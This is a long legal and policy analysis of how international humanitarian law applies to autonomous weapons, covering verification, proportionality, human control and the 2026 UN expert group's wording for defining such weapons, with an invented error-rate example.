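The judgement before launch is no less important because, as Sari rightly says, nobody can finish verifying an object before it has been found. If the crew cannot intervene later, launch is its last chance to decide whether the machine's checks will be good enough in that place and for as long as the weapon is active.

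### Proportionality when nobody knows the target

Proportionality raises the same problem of timing. People cannot precisely assess the expected civilian harm or the military advantage without knowing what the weapon will strike and what is near it. Sari argues that the rule therefore applies only once the weapon has selected a target. The ICRC wants the user to make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be proportionate.

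The wording of the rule supports the ICRC's position here. It forbids launching an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and people can form expectations without knowing the exact target. A crew that sends a Harpy over a crowded town can expect civilians to be near any radar there, so it should not be able to postpone judging the expected harm until the Harpy finds a radar. Sari does not excuse such a crew, since he says planners remain bound by duties they cannot complete before launch.

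He gives them three ways to fulfil those duties:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who decides whether the strike is proportionate. This keeps the judgement with people but slows the attack and requires a working communications link.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari notes wide agreement that current systems cannot handle the contextual and value-based judgements this would take.
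- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian property. This demands less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful, because there are buildings and vehicles in most places where people fight.

Breaking off the attack is the most realistic option for a weapon operating out of contact with its operators, but its sensors must be able to detect what it is supposed to avoid. The Harpy, for example, could not detect a bus beside a radar.

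A commander can sometimes judge proportionality beforehand by considering the worst strike that is reasonably foreseeable. If even that strike would be proportionate, the commander does not need to know which strike will happen. This is possible for a fleet at sea but rarely in a city, where damage to a power line or water main can also harm people far from the explosion. The ICRC counts such indirect effects if the attacker could reasonably foresee them.

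The military advantage can change as well. Destroying an enemy's last working radar may open a route for aircraft, but destroying an identical one may matter little once the fighting has moved elsewhere. The ICRC accepts that strikes by loitering weapons on several radars may form part of one larger attack on an air-defence system. Planners can then judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. They cannot do this for unrelated strikes that a weapon makes during one long flight.

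Article 57(3) also applies when a weapon ranks targets. An attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose a SPICE-250-type weapon finds two identical guns, one in a field and one beside a clinic. If it ranks targets only by military value, it could pick the gun beside the clinic. People would have to include danger to civilians in the ranking before launch, and the weapon would have to be able to recognise that danger.

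### Calling off an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft may see a school bus approaching and divert the missile. If a weapon sends back no information, the danger may never become apparent to anyone.

An attacker should not be able to escape the duty by choosing a weapon that leaves the crew unable to monitor the attack. The ICRC addresses this through the duty to take precautions when choosing weapons, which may rule out an autonomous weapon altogether. An attacker with two suitable autonomous weapons may have to use the one that people can switch off quickly. The same reasoning applies to the duty to warn civilians when circumstances permit, because it is difficult to warn them if nobody knows where the weapon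 will strike.

The ICRC wants weapons designed so that users can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate them in time. Weapons that do not allow this should be able to destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them. But the ICRC does not accept these devices as sufficient precautions on their own.

An automatic abort fulfils the legal duty only if it responds to the facts that make an attack unlawful. The Harpy aborts when its target radar stops transmitting, so it protects whatever is nearby only by accident. If the radar keeps transmitting while civilians gather around it, the Harpy continues its dive.

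### People who surrender or are wounded

Approving a category of target in advance is much harder when the targets are people. The category "enemy soldiers" includes soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the law protects both. Someone therefore has to repeat the legal characterisation for each person at the time of the strike.

According to the ICRC, a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical help. A soldier approaching to surrender could produce a similar motion-sensor reading to one who is attacking. Better image recognition might help with some of these cases, but the weapon would also have to infer the person's intent.

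Sari's analysis of the Harpy and the SPICE-250 does not solve this problem, because both examples involve attacks on equipment. His general test is whether a machine can perform an element of verification to the standard the law requires of people. Current weapons would probably fail that test when used against people in most battles. Sari's test would allow their use against people if they improved enough, while the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit that use.

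Even a weapon that a person aims can strike someone who is surrendering. A pilot may lock a small drone on to a soldier, who then raises their hands during the drone's final dive. The law requires the pilot to break off if they still can. If they can't, they have at least judged that particular person a few seconds earlier. An autonomous weapon searching for soldiers might strike someone its user has never seen, hours after the user last made any judgement.

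### How long an assessment stays valid

In a 2021 SIPRI report, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac asked how far in advance people may make the assessments the law requires. According to Sari, they also left open how long an assessment stays valid after the weapon is activated and whether users must keep it current.

The law does not set a fixed period for which a legal assessment remains valid. If users must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, they should rely on an assessment only until such a change could make the attack unlawful. That period depends partly on the target. A warship usually remains a military objective throughout a war, while a requisitioned civilian vehicle may stop being one within hours. This is one reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

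The surroundings can change even if the target does not. If refugees start using an empty road beside a radar, an attack on the radar may no longer be proportionate. A longer search leaves more time for such changes. Sari cites a description of the HARM as having only a short time to find its target, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Some mines remain active for far longer, and the 1996 protocol contains measures to limit how long they can work.

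### An invented example: launchers and lorries

A calculation with invented figures shows how time and place affect the reliability of a weapon's choices. Suppose that target-recognition software detects 95 per cent of rocket launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. All the lorries are civilian, and the software examines each vehicle once.

In an area with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, the software flags on average 9.5 launchers and 10 lorries. Although it mistakes only 1 lorry in 100 for a launcher, just over half of the vehicles it flags are lorries. With only 20 lorries in the area, it flags on average 9.5 launchers and 0.2 lorries, so about 98 per cent of its flags are correct.

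With L launchers and N lorries, the share of flags that are correct is 0.95L / (0.95L + 0.01N). The table applies this formula to several situations, with stricter software in the last row.

| Situation | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launchers, 1,000 lorries | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10 launchers, 20 lorries | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 10 launchers, 20 lorries at first and 100 more each hour for two and a half hours | 9.5 | 2.7 | 78% |
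| 1 launcher, 20 lorries | 0.95 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 10 launchers, 1,000 lorries, with stricter software that detects 80% of launchers and mistakes 0.1% of lorries | 8 | 1 | 89% |

A flag in the crowded area would not meet even Norway's standard that a target be more likely than not a lawful one. A flag in the quiet area would easily meet it, although lawyers could still argue about whether 98 per cent is enough for a particular attack. For 90 per cent of its flags to be correct, the original software could be used only where there were at most about ten lorries per launcher. For 99 per cent, there would have to be slightly fewer lorries than launchers.

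The length of an attack matters even if no new vehicles arrive. If the launchers leave or earlier strikes destroy them, the lorries make up more of what remains. The software may also examine the same lorry repeatedly, with another chance of a mistake each time. If each look were independent, ten looks would raise the chance of flagging a lorry from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. But errors about the same lorry are likely to be related, so the increase would probably be smaller.

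These percentages cover only one part of verification. They do not show whether a correctly identified launcher is beside a hospital. The error rates may also change in war, for example if the enemy disguises launchers as lorries.

SIPRI points out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to lethal action, while one by decision-support software causes harm only if people act on it. In the crowded area, a person could examine each of the roughly twenty flagged vehicles before a strike, but this would help only if the person did not simply trust the software. Without such a check, the army would need much better software or a search area that excluded the traffic.

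In the quiet area, strict limits on place and time might be enough to control the risk of mistaken identity, especially if someone could switch the weapon off when traffic appeared. If the road were due to reopen at dawn, the crew would have to end the search before then or reassess the risk.

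## What states mean by human judgement and control

Most governments in the Geneva talks accept that people can sometimes make all their judgements before launching a weapon. They disagree about when this is enough and what people must still be able to do after launch. Much of this disagreement has taken the form of arguments over a few words.

### Three formulas

Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the expert group that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out token involvement, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. A user needs enough information to foresee what the weapon will do, and some power to act on that information. The phrase does not settle how much information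 is enough, or whether the user must be able to act until impact. A Harpy that nobody can recall would fail Noel Sharkey's conditions, which include the ability to abort, but a looser reading would allow its use over an empty sea.

The United States' Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deliberately omits the word "control". An officer who decides where, when and why to launch a Harpy has exercised judgement, even if nobody can steer it later. The Pentagon decides case by case what counts as "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, notes that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often claim that it does.

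The American formula is also easy to change, because it is policy and not law. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be revised within 90 days, and the government had not published a revision by late September, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). A U.S. Senate bill would put a human-judgement requirement for autonomous weapons into statute, which a defence secretary could not rewrite.

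The expert group's formula was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and lets the amount of each vary. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a 2025 consultation. For it, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people may sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts its search.

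The formula requires enough human involvement for the weapon's use and effects to comply with the law. It does not specify who decides what a context permits. Sri Lanka's delegate raised this problem in September 2026, at the last session of the United Nations expert group, according to the machine-made transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). She warned that armed forces could cite the operational context to lower the level of control whenever fighting became difficult. The United Arab Emirates took the opposite view, that no single model of control could suit every situation.

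### Control over the weapon or over its effects

During that session the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegates discussed the change for hours. Israel supported it because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself. Norway regarded the old phrase as already a major concession and was sceptical of the change, but would consider it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the human role clear.

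The United Nations transcript shows that many of these delegations were closer to agreement than the argument suggests. Norway, Bulgaria, Denmark and China all accepted that control need not be constant and direct. The ICRC explained that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. This requirement follows from the existing ban on attacks whose effects nobody can limit, and it is a more useful description of control than any of the three formulas. A gunner cannot control a shell in flight, but controls its effects by choosing the target, the shell and the moment to fire.

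States disagreed more deeply about whether human control is itself a legal duty. Australia and Israel held that it is only a means of complying with the law. On that view, a state that complied by other means would have broken no rule. Belgium did not want the text reduced to a restatement of existing law, and reminded the group that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for states that had started from "meaningful human control". Denmark took a middle position. It accepted that no explicit rule requires human control, but said that using an autonomous weapon lawfully always requires some human involvement.

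### From formulas to controls

The measures listed alongside the phrase "human judgement and control" give it its practical content. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 included four limits on the scale of an operation: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group's 2023 report already included limits for states to place on target types, duration and scope.

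Each limit addresses a different danger. Restricting the Harpy to air-defence radars prevents it from attacking vehicles. A boundary at sea keeps it away from the port, and a time limit ends the search before the ferry service resumes. None of these limits makes the others less necessary, because a weapon confined to one type of target can still search for it in the wrong place.

States disagreed most about whether to include the number of attacks. The chair's suggestions in September left it out, which Denmark welcomed. Others thought that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway and Nigeria wanted it restored. Norway argued that if a weapon must stop after a set number of attacks and wait for fresh authorisation, a person has a chance to check whether it is still doing what the commander intended.

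Arithmetic supports Norway on capping the number of strikes. If a weapon's choices are right 98 per cent of the time, as on the quiet road in the invented example of launchers and lorries, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike after n strikes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent after 5 strikes and 64 per cent after 50. The cap limits how much damage a faulty weapon can do before anyone checks it, though it does not make individual strikes more accurate. This limit matters most if the mistakes are not independent and an enemy decoy causes the same error every time. The cap adds nothing for a Harpy, which destroys itself with its first strike, but it can limit the damage done by a swarm or a reloadable gun.

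The December draft also required that a weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without a human involved. If a crew has confined a weapon to a square of sea, for example, the weapon must not be able to enlarge that area when it finds nothing there. The other limits depend on this control, because a weapon that could change them would not be bound by them. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium pointed out that "a human" might be someone at the manufacturer who approves a change the weapon proposes, and wanted the text to specify a person operating the system. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that lead to violations of the law, arguing that lawful software updates may happen without anyone involved in real time. That would make the control much weaker, because nobody could tell that a change was unlawful until they had examined its results.

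The December draft also included deactivation, which states could provide through a switch that works in time, a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or neutralises itself, or both. A working switch lets an operator react if a fishing boat enters the area, whereas a self-destruct timer ends the danger at a fixed moment, whatever happens before then.

Other controls concern people. In a responsible chain of command, an identifiable officer authorises the use and others can trace the decision. The December draft added guidance, training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do, and "understandable human-machine interfaces". The interface matters because even a well-trained crew cannot judge a weapon's reliability on a particular coast if all it sees is a green light.

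States disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "where appropriate". The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum. They set no maximum area or time, and two of them required only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon. The United States asked for stricter wording on this point than the ICRC was defending. Its delegate said that being able to limit a weapon's effects is not enough to satisfy the law, and that people need to actually limit them as far as the rules require.

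### When limits can replace supervision

Limits set in advance can replace a supervisor if, for as long as the weapon is active, anything likely to match its target profile is and remains a lawful target, and the expected civilian harm from a strike does not become excessive. A Phalanx defending a ship on the open ocean comes close to meeting these conditions, because few things other than missiles approach a warship at a missile's speed. A supervisor can help by switching the gun off before a friendly helicopter returns, but can add very little once a missile is seconds away.

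The United Nations transcript also records an Irish proposal that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected, using air defence as its example, that a person could not intervene meaningfully in the short time available, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, though an autonomous weapon's own computer might still abort the attack after that point. Whether it aborts when it should would depend on the weapon's sensors.

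Norway answered these objections best. It read the Irish wording to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. For a gun firing at a missile, the judgement comes when the captain switches on the automatic mode, and no further judgement is needed in the next few seconds. For a munition that searches for two and a half hours, the duty of constant care may require a new assessment halfway through. If it does, and the crew cannot act on that assessment, the crew has lost the control that Norway's reading requires.

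Limits on area and duration cannot substitute for human judgement when the relevant facts can change within those limits. A commander can restrict a weapon to attacking military lorries at one road junction for twenty minutes, but a bus may still pull up beside a lorry. A smaller area and a shorter time make this less likely. They help much less when the targets are people, because a soldier can surrender however small the area or short the time. Ordinary landmines fail for a simpler reason, because their position limits the area but nothing limits how long they stay active.

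The chair's text allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the anticipated effects of the attack would be lawful. Pakistan worried that a commander could satisfy this paragraph by making that determination in good faith, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel found the same words too demanding, since they might require a person to make a determination for every use. The United States offered a compromise in response to Ireland's concern about long gaps between the human judgement and the strike. It proposed measures for monitoring the weapon and intervening, for example by calling off an attack, but only "to the extent feasible".

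That qualification is reasonable for a crew whose data link the enemy has jammed, but less reasonable for a government that chose to buy a weapon without a data link.

### A strict default with agreed exceptions

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a way to let human control vary without leaving each army to decide how much it needs. They argue that human control has three purposes: a person should be able to stop a malfunction from causing an unlawful attack, someone must be in a position to bear legal responsibility, and a moral agent, not a machine, should make decisions that affect people's lives and property.

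They measure control on a scale that Sharkey devised:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting the attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

By default, their model requires the more stringent levels of control for every weapon. States may accept a lower level only for exceptions listed in an international agreement, because they are all convinced that it would still serve all three purposes. The stated reason for this default is uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave. An army would therefore need an exception before using a weapon at a lower level of control, even if nobody had shown the weapon to be dangerous.

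A HARM fired at a known radar meets the first level, as does a small drone whose pilot has locked it on to a tank. The Phalanx in automatic mode is at the fourth or fifth level, depending on whether anyone has time to veto the engagement, and would need an exception. Shipboard defence against missiles is an obvious candidate for one. The Harpy is at the fifth level, and states would have to decide whether to write an exception for radars at sea.

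The default would forbid some attacks that are lawful today, including the Harpy's search of an empty sea. This is an objection to it, but the proposal is for a new rule, and new rules on weapons usually forbid something that was lawful. An exception for air defence would address Singapore's point about speed, if states agree to write one.

That proviso is the main difficulty. In a forum that works by consensus, any state can block an exception, and states that rely on autonomous weapons would have little reason to join a treaty that banned those weapons until their rivals agreed to an exception. A list of exceptions would also become outdated as weapons changed. The scale is flawed too, because it records who acts and when, but not how tightly people have limited the weapon beforehand. A Harpy is at the fifth level whether it is confined to a patch of ocean or free to fly over a city. The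 exceptions would therefore have to specify place, target and time, and would closely resemble the expert group's list of measures.

Still, the model addresses Sri Lanka's concern better than "context-appropriate" does. The expert group's formula lets the army using the weapon judge its own context, while a strict default requires that army to persuade other governments first.

### How the text changed during 2026

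The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026 and a revision on 3 September. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. The table compares the December draft with the July draft and the developments of that last week.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control", not necessarily constant or direct | "Control and human judgment" |
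| Legal assessment by a person | Included, with "due regard for ethical considerations" | Kept | Human review and ethics removed, according to the Washington Post |
| Limits on scale | Target types, duration, area and number of attacks | All four kept | Chair's suggestions omitted the number of attacks |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Removed | ICRC asked for a stricter version |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without a person | Kept | Still in the text hours before adoption |
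| Deactivation | Timely, or by self-destruction or similar means | Kept | United States proposed "to the extent feasible" |
| Predictable and reliable functions | No separate requirement | Required | Removed, according to the Washington Post |

The formula no longer included the word "context-appropriate", but the chair moved the idea to a separate paragraph, which listed the operational context and the weapon's characteristics among the factors that people should consider.

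The requirement on predictability lasted only a short time in this form. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. By July, according to the ICRC, the text also required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and required traceability and explainability. Some form of the requirement remained on 3 September, when Armenia thanked the chair for keeping safeguards on reliability.

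### What the United States and Russia had removed

Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt on the final day of the talks. According to a Washington Post account of 26 September, summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), diplomats from the two countries then spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts. The diplomats removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and one for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

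The loss of "human review" is probably smaller than the phrase suggests. The December draft contained no rule that a person must check every target a machine selects. Its nearest provision called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular of the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander could have made that assessment before launch. If the newspaper meant this provision, the deletion removed only an express statement that a person must make the legal assessment.

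Several controls were still in the text a few hours before its adoption, when Türkiye stated its position. Its statement, in a UN transcript, refers to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters, and a paragraph on legal reviews that says "must" where the December draft had said "should". Türkiye read paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, within parameters that a person had already authorised.

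The lettering of that paragraph is slight evidence that the delegates may have reworded the human assessment instead of striking it out entirely. In the chair's draft of 3 September, the assessment appears to have been in a subparagraph split off from the one on the chain of command, and mission parameters came under (d). Mission parameters were still under (d) a day later.

The American delegation had proposed such a rewording earlier in the week. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that the law always requires an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths and damage, and not an assessment "of legal obligation". It said that a responsible chain of command and steps to limit civilian harm are also always necessary, but that intervention and self-destruction are sometimes not feasible. It objected to deactivation "in a timely manner"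 because the law sets no abstract time limits on weapons, and preferred wording based on the 1996 mines protocol, under which a weapon should neutralise itself once it no longer serves its military purpose.

The American wording on effects has some merit because it specifies what a commander should assess. But even with a forecast of casualties, someone must still decide whether they would be excessive and whether the object is a lawful target. These legal questions are easier to overlook when a text mentions only the forecast.

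The recorded objection to predictability comes from the chair, not from either government. According to a United Nations transcript, he said when presenting his revised draft on 3 September that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of the law of armed conflict, or as having a shared meaning. He kept the paragraph and tried to clarify it. The objection has some merit. A reliable weapon works as designed, while a predictable one does what its users expect, so a mine can be highly reliable even though no one can predict who will step on it. Better definitions would have answered the objection as well as deletion did.

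Neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions. A week later, Russia's delegate gave the country's general public argument, that existing law already applies in full and nobody has made a convincing case for adding to it. On that reasoning, every measure in the list either repeats what the law already requires or adds a requirement Russia does not want.

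Existing law covers part of what was deleted, since it already forbids attacks whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The July text added a duty on states to make the weapon itself predictable, including through testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Without that duty, more depends on the crew at the moment of launch, when they can't easily find out whether the software is reliable. The 谭 report notes the irony that the Pentagon's 2023 directive, then still under revision, contains several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva.

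Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report does not reflect all the progress the group had made, but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. How many weapons the report's remaining controls would apply to depends on how it characterises an autonomous weapon, in the paragraph the chair left until last.

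## How the definition of an autonomous weapon is built, word by word

Paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report determines which weapons the report's prohibitions and controls would cover. The experts called its definition a "working characterization" because they were not drafting a treaty. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep the July version, which it considered workable, and not to narrow its scope, but delegates rewrote several phrases in the last week. Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), calls the formula a mixed success because it is detailed but leaves key questions unresolved.

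The opening sentence has five parts:

- "A combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together." At least one part must be a weapon, so software that only proposes targets does not qualify by itself. The parts may be in different places, such as a radar on a hill and a launcher in the next valley.
- "Capable of." A system counts if it can do what follows, even if its owner rarely uses it that way.
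- "Identifying, selecting, and engaging a target." The system must be able to do all three. This leaves out a missile that only steers itself towards a ship its crew has chosen.
- "In a way that results in loss of life." This leaves out a jammer that finds enemy radios and drowns them in noise. It lets in weapons aimed at objects if their force could also kill.
- "Without intervention by a human being operating the system." A weapon that cannot fire until its operator approves is outside. One that an operator merely watches is inside, because it can go ahead if the operator does nothing. Programmers are not operating the weapon, so their earlier work does not count as intervention.

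Three subparagraphs qualify this sentence. Subparagraph A concerns targets that people have chosen in advance, B concerns attacks that kill nobody, and C leaves states free to change the characterisation later or exclude whole types of system.

### "And", "or" and three circles

Three overlapping circles can represent the systems that can identify targets by themselves, those that can select them, and those that can engage them. The circles form seven regions, one for each combination of functions.

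A disjunctive definition joins the functions with "or" and covers all seven regions. It would include a remotely fired gun whose software spots vehicles and leaves everything else to a soldier, because the gun identifies targets. It would also include the missile that homes in on a ship its crew chose, because the missile engages the target. A cumulative definition joins the functions with "and", so it covers only the region where all three circles overlap. The Harpy falls in that region because it finds a radar, selects it and dives into it.

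One draft used a hybrid, "identify and/or select, and engage". It covered anything in the "engage" circle that was also in at least one of the other two, which is three of the seven regions. If I, S and E are the circles for "identify", "select" and "engage", then "or" gives I ∪ S ∪ E, the hybrid gives (I ∪ S) ∩ E, and "and" gives I ∩ S ∩ E.

When a definition joins its verbs with "or", adding another verb can only widen it. With "and", an added verb can only narrow it, and a state that wants its weapon excluded needs to show only that people perform one of the listed functions. Delegates therefore argued about whether to include "identify" as well as about which connector to use.

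### How the verbs changed

Sari traces the formula through more than a decade of papers and drafts.

| Date | Functions | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Acquire, track, select and attack | An ICRC proposal with four separate functions |
| 2015 | Select and attack | In the ICRC's new version, "select" included searching, detecting, identifying and tracking |
| 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement | The expert group's first agreed conclusion on the point |
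| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage | Also covered systems that support these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | No mention of support |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | The chair understood "select" to include identifying |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | A system still counted if an operator set the target's parameters |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | New exclusion for targets that the attackers determine |
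| September 2026 | Identify, select and engage | "Operating together", "capable of" and loss of life added |

The choice between "and" and "or" can mislead if read on its own. The August 2024 text used "and", but its clause on support could have brought a great deal of targeting software within the definition. Draft treaty articles submitted by the United States, Australia and others in 2023 used "and" in the preamble and "or" in an article. In 2025, supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion in support, although Sari points out that it uses "or".

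### Closing loopholes and sparing lawful weapons

The chair's summary of the first 2025 session, which Sari quotes, attributes the dispute to two visions of the future instrument. Some delegations wanted a broad characterisation that would cover every autonomous weapon. Others feared that this would prohibit or regulate weapons that armed forces already use lawfully and that these delegations did not regard as autonomous.

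In March 2026 some delegations warned that the draft might cover lawful weapons, such as homing missiles and other "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance from their crew after launch. According to a United Nations transcript of the August session, Czechia did not want the definition to automatically cover air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. These defences have seconds to react and often protect civilians as well as soldiers.

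An "and" list raises worries about loopholes because a weapon must meet every condition on the list to fall under the definition. A government could say that people "identified" the targets when they wrote the target profile, or that an operator "selected" them by approving whatever the machine proposed. Either claim would take the weapon out of the definition without changing how it operates.

France observed at the same session that leaving a system out of the definition creates no legal void, because the law of armed conflict still governs its use. This should only partly reassure those who fear loopholes, because an excluded weapon would have to meet the rules on distinction and proportionality but would not be subject to any additional controls.

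### Five meanings of "identify"

Supporters of the cumulative reading appear to have won, since the adopted text requires all three functions. How much difference this makes depends on what the verbs mean, and the expert group never agreed on a definition of "identify". Sari finds at least five senses of the word in the group's records.

- The munition identifies something when its sensors detect an object against the background.
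- It identifies a launcher when it recognises the particular one that its crew told it to strike.
- It identifies a launcher when it matches an object to the stored profile for launchers.
- People identify the targets before launch, when they decide what counts as a launcher and build that profile.
- Someone identifies a target in law by judging that the object is a military objective.

With an "and" list, the meaning of "identify" could largely determine which weapons the definition covers. If detecting a target is enough, nearly every weapon with a seeker can identify. If only the legal judgement counts, the Harpy does not identify anything, because people judged hostile radars to be lawful targets before launch. The definition might then cover no existing weapon.

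Sari considers profile matching the dominant sense of "identify". A text that delegates discussed on 5 September 2025 would have adopted this sense by defining identification as scanning an environment and matching a person or object to a pre-determined profile. The ICRC had proposed this definition, reversing its earlier practice of treating identification as part of selection. The chair restored "identify" in the December draft but left out the definition.

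The chair instead added subparagraph A to the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. It provides that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". This closes the most obvious loophole. An army can no longer argue that its weapon falls outside the definition because people wrote the target profile. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few of the observers the chair consulted in January thought the subparagraph inadequate. The legal sense of "identify" also persists. In March 2026 several delegations welcomed the word's return because they thought it brought the text closer to the principle of distinction.

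South Africa wanted to add "positively" before "identify", according to a United Nations transcript. Its delegate argued that this would bring certainty and reliability into the characterisation and help with accountability. It would probably have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that often mistook lorries for launchers could not positively identify anything and so would have fallen outside the definition and its controls. Reliability should instead be a requirement for the weapons that the definition covers. The adopted wording does not include "positively".

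### A wider meaning for "select"

If identifying and selecting are separate functions, selecting must mean something narrower than finding and recognising a target. Sari takes it to mean that someone or something chooses one course of action over another and commits to it. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, on choosing between several military objectives, uses the word this way. The International Criminal Court has likewise described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack".

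Even in this narrow sense, people and machines both play a part in selecting a target. A Harpy's crew decides that it will attack radars, and the Harpy then selects the particular radar. The question of whether "the machine" selects the target therefore has no simple answer.

Sari uses this to criticise the "and/or" formula, which adds two categories that cover almost no systems. In the first, the machine identifies and engages targets while people make every choice. People have then chosen the target in advance, and the June 2026 text excludes such systems anyway. In the second, people do all the identifying and the machine selects and engages. Analysts would establish what each object is and then leave the choice of target to a computer, which Sari considers neither efficient nor prudent. If the computer only applied preset criteria to an object that people had already singled out, those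 people would in effect have chosen the target.

He would return to "select and engage", with "select" covering identification and everything else that leads to the choice of a target. Some of that work is hard to class as either identifying or selecting. An officer who checks the quality of intelligence neither produces new information about the target nor chooses it, and nor does an engineer who sets a match threshold. Under the inclusive reading, lawyers could stop arguing about connectors and ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the weapon.

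Treating identification as part of selection describes targeting better, but it changes which weapons the definition covers less than one might expect. If selecting always involves identifying, "select and engage" covers the same intermediate cases as the three-verb list. The two-verb wording does prevent a state from taking a weapon out of the definition by pointing to one piece of identification that people carried out.

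Sari's reading also needs a cut-off, because the division of labour between people and machines is a matter of degree, while a weapon either meets the definition or does not. If people perform nine of the tasks in selection and the weapon performs one, the inclusive verb does not settle whether the weapon is covered. Sari's analysis relies on the exclusion for preselected targets to provide the cut-off, so which weapons are covered depends largely on that exclusion.

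### Targets that people have already chosen

The June 2026 text added that a system is outside the characterisation when the people behind an attack, from its planners to those who carry it out, have already chosen "the specific target or group of targets". For example, if the crew firing a HARM anti-radar missile has already chosen one radar, the missile does not select the target.

Under the preceding sentence, a system still meets the definition if people determine only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. So a weapon falls outside the definition if people choose a specific radar as its target, but within it if they specify only a type of radar.

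Groups of targets are harder to define. A crew might send munitions against twelve tanks that it has photographed in a wood, or against all the tanks in a valley. On 31 August the chair proposed writing "specific group of targets". Panama, Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate argued that the chair's version could let a system pick individual targets from a broader category, while "group of specific targets" made clear that a person had determined each one. Mexico wanted to delete "group". The chair replied that a group of specific targets is several targets, so the word "group" would add nothing.

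According to a UN transcript of 4 September, he later interpreted a specific group as one that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they determine only a category, and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the system still meets the definition. The twelve photographed tanks are therefore a specific group, while the tanks in the valley are a category. This distinction is workable, though a munition sent against the twelve may still select which one to hit, and a civilian recovery truck may have joined them since the photograph.

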